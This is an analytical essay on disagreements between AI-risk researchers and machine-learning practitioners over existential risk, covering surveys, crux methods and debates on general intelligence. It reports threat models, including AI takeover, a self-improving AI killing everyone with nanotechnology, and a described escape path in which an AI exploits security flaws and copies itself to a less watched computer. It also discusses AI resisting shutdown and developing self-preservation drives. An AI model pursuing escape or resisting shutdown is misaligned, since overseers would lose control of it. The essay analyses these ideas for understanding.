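# Why AI-risk researchers and machine-learning practitioners disagree, and which of their disputes evidence can settle

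## The two groups, the gap between them and the argument in dispute

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Two groups do most of the arguing about how likely this is. AI-risk researchers work mainly on catastrophic danger from advanced AI. Machine-learning practitioners, in universities or in industry, build or study programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. On average, AI-risk researchers give a much higher probability of such a catastrophe than practitioners do.

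The dispute is mostly about systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A superintelligence would be far better than the best people at nearly all of it. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is called fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or decades. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and a misaligned system pursues other goals. Researchers often define these terms in their own ways, especially AGI, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between surveys.

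### Builders on both sides

The two groups overlap, so the dispute is not simply between outsiders who fear the technology and insiders who understand it. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He once led alignment work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and had just joined its board when he gave a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records that he began by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development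 continues at full speed, and hoped it was lower because governments might step in. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published the following week, Patel (2026) pressed him for a figure for the next year alone, and he answered that it looked more like 10% than 1%.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects similar estimates from other builders. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, with no time limit stated. A milder worry is much more common within the companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI firms, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They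 asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Signing doesn't commit anyone to a probability of extinction, but it is evidence against the idea that people who build these systems see nothing to worry about.

Equally eminent builders see almost no risk of this kind. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate of an AI catastrophe at below 0.01%, Hinton's at 10 to 20% and Bengio's at 20%, so the other two estimates are at least a thousand times LeCun's. The figures are loose, since some people mean extinction and others any permanent loss of human power, but different definitions could not plausibly account for a gap that large. LeCun and Hinton both know how neural networks work, so a lack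 of technical knowledge does not explain their disagreement.

### How large the gap is

Famous individuals may be unusual, so the size of the gap has to be measured with surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the most careful large one, which polled 2,778 researchers with recent papers at six leading AI venues in October 2023. Each respondent received one of three questions about catastrophe. The 1,321 people who received the first gave a median probability of 5% that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their mean answer was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers.

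The 5% median is too sensitive to small shifts in the answers to be treated as precise. The second question named a particular cause, human inability to control advanced AI. That outcome is a special case of the one in the first question, so it cannot be more probable, yet its median was 10%. The answers hardly differed, with 47% of respondents giving at least 10% on the first question and 51% on the second. Because those shares fall on either side of half, a four-point difference was enough to double the median. The more reliable finding is that, on any of the three wordings, between about two-fifths and half of these researchers thought the chance of extinction or something like it was at least one in ten.

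The respondents also don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction. The typical respondent also leaned towards a slow takeoff. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after that point, and a 60% chance after thirty years.

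Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that the survey may have been biased towards alarm, because AI Impacts, which runs it, has ties to the AI-safety community and because worried researchers might be keener to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this fairly well. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and got replies from 15%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the result does not depend on enthusiasts for the subject.

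The second criticism, made by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, is that asking for a probability of extinction treats AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other concerns. In mid-2024 they asked more than 4,000 researchers, in an open question, what one thing about AI worried them most. Answers varied widely. The most common was malicious use, at 11%, while only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks.

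The two surveys' results are compatible, though readers on each side have reasons to prefer one of them. A researcher can give a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud, because fraud is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues measured how many practitioners put extinction at the top of their list of concerns, and very few do. Their sample is the weaker of the two. The 7.6% response rate they report counts everyone who opened the survey, but the 4,260 responses they analysed come from about 4% of the people they invited.

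Both surveys are old for this field. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and said the results were coming soon, but seems not to have published them. There are hints that opinion has moved. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most hopeful, and 35% chose a slower one. The questions differ too much to treat the change as a trend.

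The best figures for the other group come from February 2026, when the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed its participants, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and neighbouring fields. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so the lowest was equal to the practitioners' median.

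The gap is usually stated as a fivefold difference between medians. That is probably about right, but three things make the comparison inexact. The surveys were more than two years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in between. The summit question covered only the period to 2100, while the first of the 2023 questions had no end date. The summit's organisers also chose whom to invite, and some commenters complained that they had drawn heavily on one intellectual circle. People who think the danger is small also rarely make it their career. Selection can change such numbers a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5% on a reworded version of the 2023 question before the event began.

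The groups also expect advanced AI at different times, but the dates depend heavily on how it is defined. The summit participants, for whom AGI meant AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, gave a median date of 2033. The 2023 respondents put an even chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2047. That term meant machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When Grace and colleagues asked a different random subset about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116. The two questions were about nearly the same event, yet the answers were about seventy years apart, several times the gap between the two groups.

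### Which beliefs separate them

We can't infer much about an expert's reasons from their probability of doom. To investigate those reasons in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked experts how far they agreed with nine statements. He based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. He emailed 1,090 people, about 10% responded, and the final sample was 111, mostly academics. The table gives the average agreement for five of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

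| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

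The last row is surprising because the groups almost agree on whether advanced AI will come to protect itself. They disagree about whether that matters. Safety researchers reject the off switch as a safeguard nearly as strongly as the scale allows, while academics average just below the neutral point. The practitioners are close to neutral on most of the statements. The averages show a small group with firm views and a larger one that is divided or unsure, rather than two groups with opposite convictions.

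For the first row, Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. This is a much higher standard than matching people across most intellectual work, and respondents may have been doubting that current methods could meet it. But practitioners were also sceptical when the question was worded differently. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

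The averages for safety researchers come from very few people. This group made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten of the 111, and most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. As few as seven may have rated the statements, since every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh. If so, one person moving one step along the scale would shift the average by 0.14. The gaps of more than a point and a half in the second and third rows would probably remain in a larger sample, but the gap of about a third of a point in the last row might well vanish or grow.

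In Field's most quoted result, 63% of the experts surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This central concept in AI safety is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because those help with almost any goal. Experts who knew it less well were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. A similar pattern held for scalable oversight, the study of how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

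The data don't support so strong a conclusion. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the "overstated" claim was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation also doesn't show which causes which. Reading about the danger may make people worry, but worried people also look for things to read, and people who find the first few pages silly won't learn the terms. Field ran a small test of the first possibility, randomly assigning participants to read one of four short passages and then asking them about the statements again. Three passages were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were not statistically significant. Participants read for only five minutes, however, so the effect of serious study remains unknown.

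Many practitioners, in turn, think the other side misunderstands AI research. When Grace and colleagues asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risk come from such misunderstanding, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field's data give that view a little support, since his more worried participants knew slightly less about the technical side of machine learning. Each group can point to something the other has not studied, but neither can show that studying it would change the other's mind.

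### The argument for catastrophe

The argument that practitioners are being asked to accept has several steps, and they may not all reject the same one. Its best-known advocate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has held for well over a decade that building superintelligence would by default lead to extinction, because aligning it is far harder than building it. In 2023 Jacob Cannell, a critic with a long-standing interest in neuroscience and deep learning, reduced Yudkowsky's case to four premises.

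1. The brain is inefficient hardware. Yudkowsky has estimated that it computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics permits at its temperature.
2. The brain's software is inefficient as well. Evolution put the mind together from special-purpose mechanisms, and a competent designer could do much better.
3. There is enormous room above the human level, in algorithms, in chips and eventually in nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule.
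4. AI minds will be alien. Human minds fill a tiny corner of the space of possible minds, and an AI will land somewhere else unless its makers aim with great precision.

These premises are then supposed to lead to catastrophe. Some team builds an AI of roughly human ability. The AI rewrites its own code, gets better at rewriting it, and far surpasses human ability, because the first three premises imply that there is a lot of room to improve. Its goals differ from people's, according to the fourth premise. It designs nanotechnology and kills everyone within days or even hours.

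The first three premises are about how powerful AI can become and how quickly. If the brain is already near the limits of what hardware and software can do, a self-improving AI soon runs out of easy gains, takeoff is slow, and people have time to notice and correct mistakes. The fourth premise is about what AI will want. If AI systems trained on human writing end up thinking and wanting much as humans do, even a very fast takeoff need not end badly. Cannell rejects all four premises, and holds that if either part of the argument fails, catastrophe is not the default outcome.

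This is why it matters how many premises the argument really has. Suppose, for illustration, that all four are necessary and independent, and that each is 80% likely. The chance that all four hold is then only about 41%. A critic can therefore make the conclusion less probable by adding premises to the argument, without refuting any of them.

Yudkowsky's defenders accuse Cannell of something close to this. The list is a critic's reconstruction, and they deny that the conclusion needs every premise on it. They object most to the first. Even if the brain is superbly efficient, they reply, an AI could run on hardware the size of a factory with its own power station, since nothing limits the size of a data centre the way a skull limits a brain. They think two premises are enough: that AI will somehow come to outmatch humanity, and that when it does, people will not know how to make it want what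 they want.

Christiano's case, in rough outline, is shorter and does not depend on the efficiency of the brain. In the interview with Patel he argued that AI may soon improve so quickly that its makers lose control partway through. The companies would find it hard to hold back a dangerous system, because their security is too weak to stop someone stealing it, and they may not yet be good enough at assessing risk to notice when things are going wrong. He thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

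Cannell himself thinks AI could end humanity, and he expects that it would do so by slowly outcompeting people in the economy. A practitioner could therefore accept all of his objections to Yudkowsky and still have reason to share Christiano's worry. To answer that worry, the practitioner would have to show that AI will stay close to human ability, that people could still stop a system that exceeded it, or that ordinary training gives such a system goals people can live with.

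## What makes a disagreement testable

The argument for AI catastrophe mixes claims that can be checked against evidence today with claims that can't, and people often defend both with equal confidence. For example, scientists can estimate how much energy the brain spends on each operation, but nobody can yet check whether people could stop a system far more intelligent than themselves. Before weighing a claim, it helps to ask what evidence would change somebody's mind and whether anyone could collect it.

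### Cruxes and double cruxes

A crux is a belief that someone's opinion depends on, so that giving up the belief would change the opinion. Sabien's handbook chapter *Double Crux* gives the example of two parents who disagree about school uniforms. One wants uniforms because she thinks they prevent bullying, and the other opposes them because he thinks they don't. Each would switch sides on learning that the other was right about bullying, so the effect of uniforms on bullying is a double crux, meaning a crux for both of them. The parents still disagree about uniforms, but they agree about what would settle the matter, and they can look at schools that introduced uniforms.

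The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught the double crux method at its workshops. CFAR advises people to define their terms first, since this alone resolves some disagreements. If the double crux they find is too vague to check, they should look for another beneath it, and repeat this until they reach one they can research or test.

Double cruxes are probably rare on difficult subjects. Most opinions about AI risk rest on many considerations, so losing one would shift a person's estimate without reversing it. CFAR acknowledges this with the example of someone who has eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough. Opponents can also have different cruxes. A perfect measurement of the brain's efficiency might change Cannell's view a lot but barely affect Yudkowsky's defenders, who don't think their conclusion depends on it. A question can be easy to test and still matter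 little to one side, which is why forecasters who debated AI risk for eight weeks tried to measure how much each crux mattered.

### Five kinds of premise

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorts the premises of arguments into five kinds, and an argument about school uniforms could include all of them. A definition fixes what a word covers, such as whether teasing counts as bullying. A current fact is a claim about how things are or have been, such as how many pupils report being bullied. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as that bullying will fall by next summer. A causal claim is a claim that one thing affects another, such as that uniforms reduce bullying. An evaluation is a judgment that something is good or bad, such as that the freedom to choose one's clothes matters more than a small fall in bullying.

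Each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy. People can settle a dispute about current facts by collecting data. Causal disputes need research, ideally an experiment for which the two sides predict different results. Forecasts get easier to judge as time passes. To resolve a disagreement over definitions, each side has to say what it means in words the other accepts. Measurement can't settle a disagreement over value judgments, so the two sides have to persuade each other on moral grounds or strike a bargain.

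The subject of an argument doesn't show whether evidence can help settle it. Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023), in *Decoding cultural conflicts*, asked Americans to read about two managers arguing over a day-care centre for employees' children. In one version, one manager expected the centre to reduce absenteeism and the other worried about legal liability. In another, they argued about whether the centre was the right thing to do or was unfair to staff who wouldn't benefit. Absence records from other companies would help with the argument about consequences but not the one about fairness. Yet the 95 participants thought the managers equally likely to reach agreement in either case, so a dispute can be open to evidence without looking easier to resolve. A follow-up was inconclusive, but a redesigned experiment with 475 people produced the expected result, that moral disagreements looked harder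 to resolve.

### What guests on one podcast disagree about

To find out which kinds of premise divide people on AI, Koçak and colleagues studied episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. Its interviews typically last two to three hours. Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, then extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and made the final choice. The models also supplied premises that an argument needed but the guest had not stated. This produced 1,943 conclusions, about three-quarters of which depended on at least one unstated premise.

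Two doctoral students checked the extraction on summaries for thirty randomly chosen speakers. They worked out the arguments for themselves before reviewing the models' versions. In the latest round they accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation and found nothing invented. This is reassuring about the extraction, but the students worked from summaries that language models had written, so they couldn't have noticed if a summary left out an argument from the interview.

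On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic, 106 were pessimistic and 16 were neutral. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except for 40 pairs that came from the same person. A pair counted as a disagreement only if nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The models judged 7,526 pairs (82%) to be disagreements, compared with only 26% of the pairs of opposing conclusions about AI and human relationships. So optimists and pessimists about existential risk mostly contradict each other rather than just talk about different dangers.

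For each disagreeing pair, the models looked for clashing premises and picked out the root disagreements, those that did not depend on any other. The table compares how often each kind of premise appeared in the arguments with how often it was the root of a disagreement, averaged across pairs.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
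| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluations | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements. Guests rely on current facts more than on any other kind of premise, but they disagree about them much less often than that would suggest. Optimists and pessimists use a similar mix of premises on any given topic, so the dispute is not between one group with data and another with moral convictions. The pessimists' most common causal story is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals competes with humanity and displaces it. Some optimists answer that AI would lack the drive to dominate or preserve itself because it is designed and did not evolve.

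Only about 15% of the root disagreements concern definitions or values, which suggests that evidence could help. The percentages are less exact than they look, because all 7,526 pairs came from fewer than 200 conclusions and a single argument can appear in dozens of pairs. When Koçak and colleagues allowed for this, causal claims still made up a larger share of root disagreements than of premises, but the difference could be anywhere from 6 to 17 percentage points.

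The classification is a bigger weakness, because the students checked only the extraction and nobody did a similar check of how the models sorted the disagreements. The DeepSeek and Anthropic models both found only 74% of the clashes about existential risk, and they agreed on the kind of disagreement in 85% of the cases they both found. One podcast's guests are also a poor sample of AI-risk researchers or of practitioners. Its conversations lean towards science and technology, so they may include fewer arguments about values.

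### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The method is easier to judge when applied to one pair of people. Fridman separately interviewed LeCun, who sees almost no risk of catastrophe, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable. LeCun argued that superintelligence will not arrive in a single event. He said engineers will start with a system as smart as a cat and gradually build smarter ones, adding guardrails along the way, much as they made turbojets safe by refining the design over decades. If some AI systems go rogue, he argued, people can use the good ones against them.

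Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The most complex software ever made would have to be free of bugs from the start and stay that way for a century or more while it modified itself. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, can approach certainty but never reach it, and an existential catastrophe would leave no second chance.

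The models found seven clashes between these arguments and traced them to three roots:

- a forecast, about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- a causal claim, about whether good AI systems could make failures recoverable by stopping rogue ones
- a current fact, about whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to risks that allow no second chance

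Koçak and colleagues describe all three as specific and researchable, which seems too hopeful. People can observe how fast AI improves, and gradual progress may be a crux for LeCun. But it doesn't look like one for Yampolskiy, because his argument about bugs applies however gradually the software arrives. A root disagreement in this study is therefore not the same as a double crux.

The question about good and rogue systems is only partly testable. Researchers could test whether today's AI systems catch each other misbehaving. They couldn't test whether this would work against a superintelligence without building one, and a failed test might cause the catastrophe. Both men could also accept every fact about past technologies and still disagree about what the historical pattern implies. Humanity survived all of those technologies, so the record would contain no unrecoverable disaster even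 if one were possible.

LeCun and Yampolskiy also apply different standards. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee safety for ever. Both conclusions can be true at once, as they are of air travel. Yampolskiy thinks extinction calls for the stricter standard, which is partly a judgement about how much risk to accept. None of the seven clashes the models listed was an evaluation, so they may have missed a difference in values here.

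The comparison also covers only the reasons that LeCun and Yampolskiy gave in public. Pablo, who wrote the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on cruxes, notes that critics often raise objections that are not their real reason for rejecting a view, and would still reject it if those objections were fully answered. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claim about private reasoning. The only ways to find out whether a stated reason is a crux are to ask the person, or to give them new evidence about it and see whether they change their mind.

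### Four classes of dispute

We can sort disputes into four classes by when evidence could settle them. This is more useful than sorting them by kind of premise, which isn't enough to tell whether anyone can settle a dispute soon. For example, a causal claim about today's models and a causal claim about superintelligence are the same kind of premise, but experiments can test only the first.

1. Answerable now by measurement or calculation. How close the brain comes to the physical limits on energy use in computing is a dispute of this class.
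2. Answerable by an experiment that someone could run now. Researchers can train a model in a particular way, for example, and see whether it resists being switched off.
3. Answerable only by waiting for a dated event. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anyone can check this in January 2027, provided they agree on what counts as replacing a developer's work.
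4. Not answerable by evidence before the outcome, or not at all because it turns on a definition or a value. Whether people could regain control of a hostile superintelligence belongs here, and so does the question of how much risk of extinction is worth taking for a cure for cancer.

Rewording a claim can change whether it is testable. "AI will transform programming" can't be proved wrong because it has no date, but Amodei's version can. Many claims also need to be split into separate questions. An experiment may show that a model trained today resists being switched off, but whether a much more capable model would do the same is a separate question, which may be unanswerable until such a model exists.

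Sceptics sometimes dismiss the whole subject because of the fourth class. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions and are closer to religion than to science. Koçak and colleagues contrast this with Yudkowsky's interview, in which he described how an AI might find security flaws, reach the internet, copy itself to a less closely watched computer, and improve there until it could kill everyone. Nobody could safely test the last step, so Andreessen's complaint is fair there, but it is wrong about the earlier steps, since researchers can measure how well a model finds security flaws. The complaint applies equally to optimists such as LeCun, whose confidence that good AI systems would defeat rogue ones is no easier to check in advance.

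Disputes over definitions are easy to mistake for disputes over facts. Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the world was already beginning to slip past AGI towards superintelligence, while Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of reaching AGI within the decade. Both run companies that build these systems, and they could probably agree on a long list of things that today's models can and cannot do, even though their statements seem to conflict. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads DeepMind's Gemini models, has said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, according to the news site The Decoder. He added that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Whether such a model is AGI depends on whether the definition requires those abilities.

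Vague words can hide a disagreement. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA official in the 1950s, whose analysts had all agreed to say in a report that something was a "serious possibility". Kent found that they had meant anything from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. Two people who both call the risk from AI "serious" may differ just as widely in how likely they think it is.

A simple way to check whether a disagreement is about a word is to restate it without that word. Someone could ask Altman and Hassabis whether any current model can learn a new job from experience as a person does, and if not, when one will. If they give the same answers, their disagreement was about the word AGI. Otherwise, they disagree about a current fact that can be checked or a forecast with a date.

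## Whether intelligence is one general ability and whether humans are near its ceiling

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect AI to become much better than people at nearly everything that gives power over the world. Some critics argue that, regardless of hardware, intelligence isn't a single ability that a machine could have far more of, or that people may already have about as much of it as anything can. This dispute is partly about facts and partly about what "intelligence" means, so it helps to begin with definitions.

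### Achieving goals in many environments

AI-risk researchers usually mean the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of situations. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this idea into a formula. They picture an agent, which could be a person or a program, taking turns with an environment. The agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well it is doing. They define the agent's intelligence, Υ(π), as a weighted total of the rewards it can expect:

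Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, described as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is one environment, such as a game of chess, described as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
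- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would get a very low score, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and so carries little weight, and Deep Blue is useless in simpler environments. A crude learner that only records which action was rewarded after each observation would score higher.

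On this definition a goal is whatever earns reward, so a highly intelligent agent could pursue any goal. The definition also allows scores far above the human level. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and always picks the action with the best expected result. People who think of intelligence this way readily accept that a machine could be far more capable than humans and have different goals, and that possibility is a large part of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

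The formula doesn't show that anyone could build such a machine. No computer could run AIXI, and nobody can calculate the score of a person or an AI model, because no program can work out K in general. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small, but a change of even ten bits alters a weight about a thousandfold.

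### Learning new skills in a particular setting

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence only makes sense relative to a problem, a body and a culture. His examples were that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. In his view, most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools and other people, so improving one brain would achieve little, just as a factory gains little from a faster conveyor belt. He expected AI to improve gradually as part of civilisation, without any single system outpacing it.

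Chollet's 2019 paper defined intelligence in a way that researchers could try to measure. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. To compare two learners fairly, a tester has to allow for what each knew at the start, how much practice each had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. A high test score is not enough to show intelligence, because a developer can raise a system's skill by giving it more training data. If two students get the same mark, one after a week of study and the other after ten years, the first is more intelligent on this definition.

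The 2019 definition doesn't support the 2017 conclusion, since a machine could in principle learn more efficiently than people do. The 2017 essay relied on other arguments. Yudkowsky answered them line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

Chollet's most theoretical argument used the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence can't exist. On his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial, because it means only that nothing beats brute-force search on random problems.

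Yudkowsky explained the flaw with a coin. Suppose it has landed heads a thousand times in a row. Among all possible sequences that start this way, half continue with heads and half with tails, so on average no forecaster can beat 50-50. But in the real world anyone would bet on heads, because real sequences usually have patterns. A simple rule for using these patterns goes back to Laplace. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails.

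Laplace's rule can learn the bias of any coin, which makes it more general than a rule that always predicts heads with 73% probability. People are more general predictors than Laplace's rule because they can also detect a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, and another system could be more general than people. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the theorem's conclusion in the same way, by giving more weight to environments with simple patterns instead of treating all environments equally.

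The essay's argument about circumstances is stronger, since every learner needs some experience. Yudkowsky replied that a learner may not need much. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go in 2017 without studying any human games. After playing against itself for three days, it was far better than any person, although human players had built up their knowledge over centuries.

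AlphaGo Zero learned quickly per day but slowly per game, because it played far more games in three days than a person could in a lifetime. Language models also learn slowly per example. Cannell estimated in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, may have trained on a thousand human lifetimes' worth of experience. For the risk argument, speed per day matters most where a computer can easily generate practice, as in games, while efficiency per example matters more where practice is slow or expensive, as in running a company or a biology laboratory.

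### Many skills and no ladder

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly (2017), a founding editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no human could do. He also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase and that a takeover by a superhuman AI is therefore a myth. He expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind that differ from ours without ranking above them.

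LeCun agrees that human intelligence is specialised. On a podcast in December 2025, The Decoder reported, he called general intelligence "complete BS" and said people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. For example, he said "we suck" at chess because human memory can't hold enough of the possible sequences of moves. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can now beat him easily.

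Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything a computer can compute, and said it was amazing that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess at all. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

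Hassabis had already conceded that any finite system must specialise to some extent, so the two sides agree that people can learn a great many things but not everything. They disagree about whether "general" should describe what a learner could do in principle or what it can do in practice, which is a choice of definition that no experiment would settle.

The choice also makes little difference to the risk. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. Such a system would be very close to what AI-risk researchers call a superintelligence. LeCun's real reason for reassurance, also reported by The Decoder, is that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. That is a claim about goals, and its strength doesn't depend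 on whether general intelligence exists.

The argument for specialists is stronger. Training one model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at some of them, and Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a DeepMind system built only to predict the shapes of proteins, as an example of what a specialized system can achieve. They conclude that tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry should be left to separate systems. But they also suggest combining specialists into larger systems, which could cover as many tasks as a single general model. Yudkowsky thinks it matters little whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred, provided that it pursues goals coherently when seen from outside.

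Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made superintelligence a widely discussed subject, set a more useful standard. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes him as writing that the profound issues arise only with machines general enough "to substitute for humans across the board". Researchers can check whether machines meet this standard one job at a time, without assuming a single scale of intelligence or requiring mastery of every possible problem.

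### One learner or many mechanisms

Yudkowsky and Cannell also disagree about where people's range of abilities comes from. Yudkowsky pictures the mind as a set of special-purpose mechanisms, an idea that comes from evolved modularity, which John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made influential in evolutionary psychology. On this view, humans can do science because they evolved some extra ingredient that other primates lack, but the human version of it is still early and clumsy.

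Cannell defends the universal learning hypothesis, the view that the brain runs one general learning method and that ability comes mostly from scale and experience. He describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. He estimates that a brain three times larger, a childhood three times longer and a few refinements gave people about ten times as much learning as their primate relatives. This was enough for language, which let people share what they knew.

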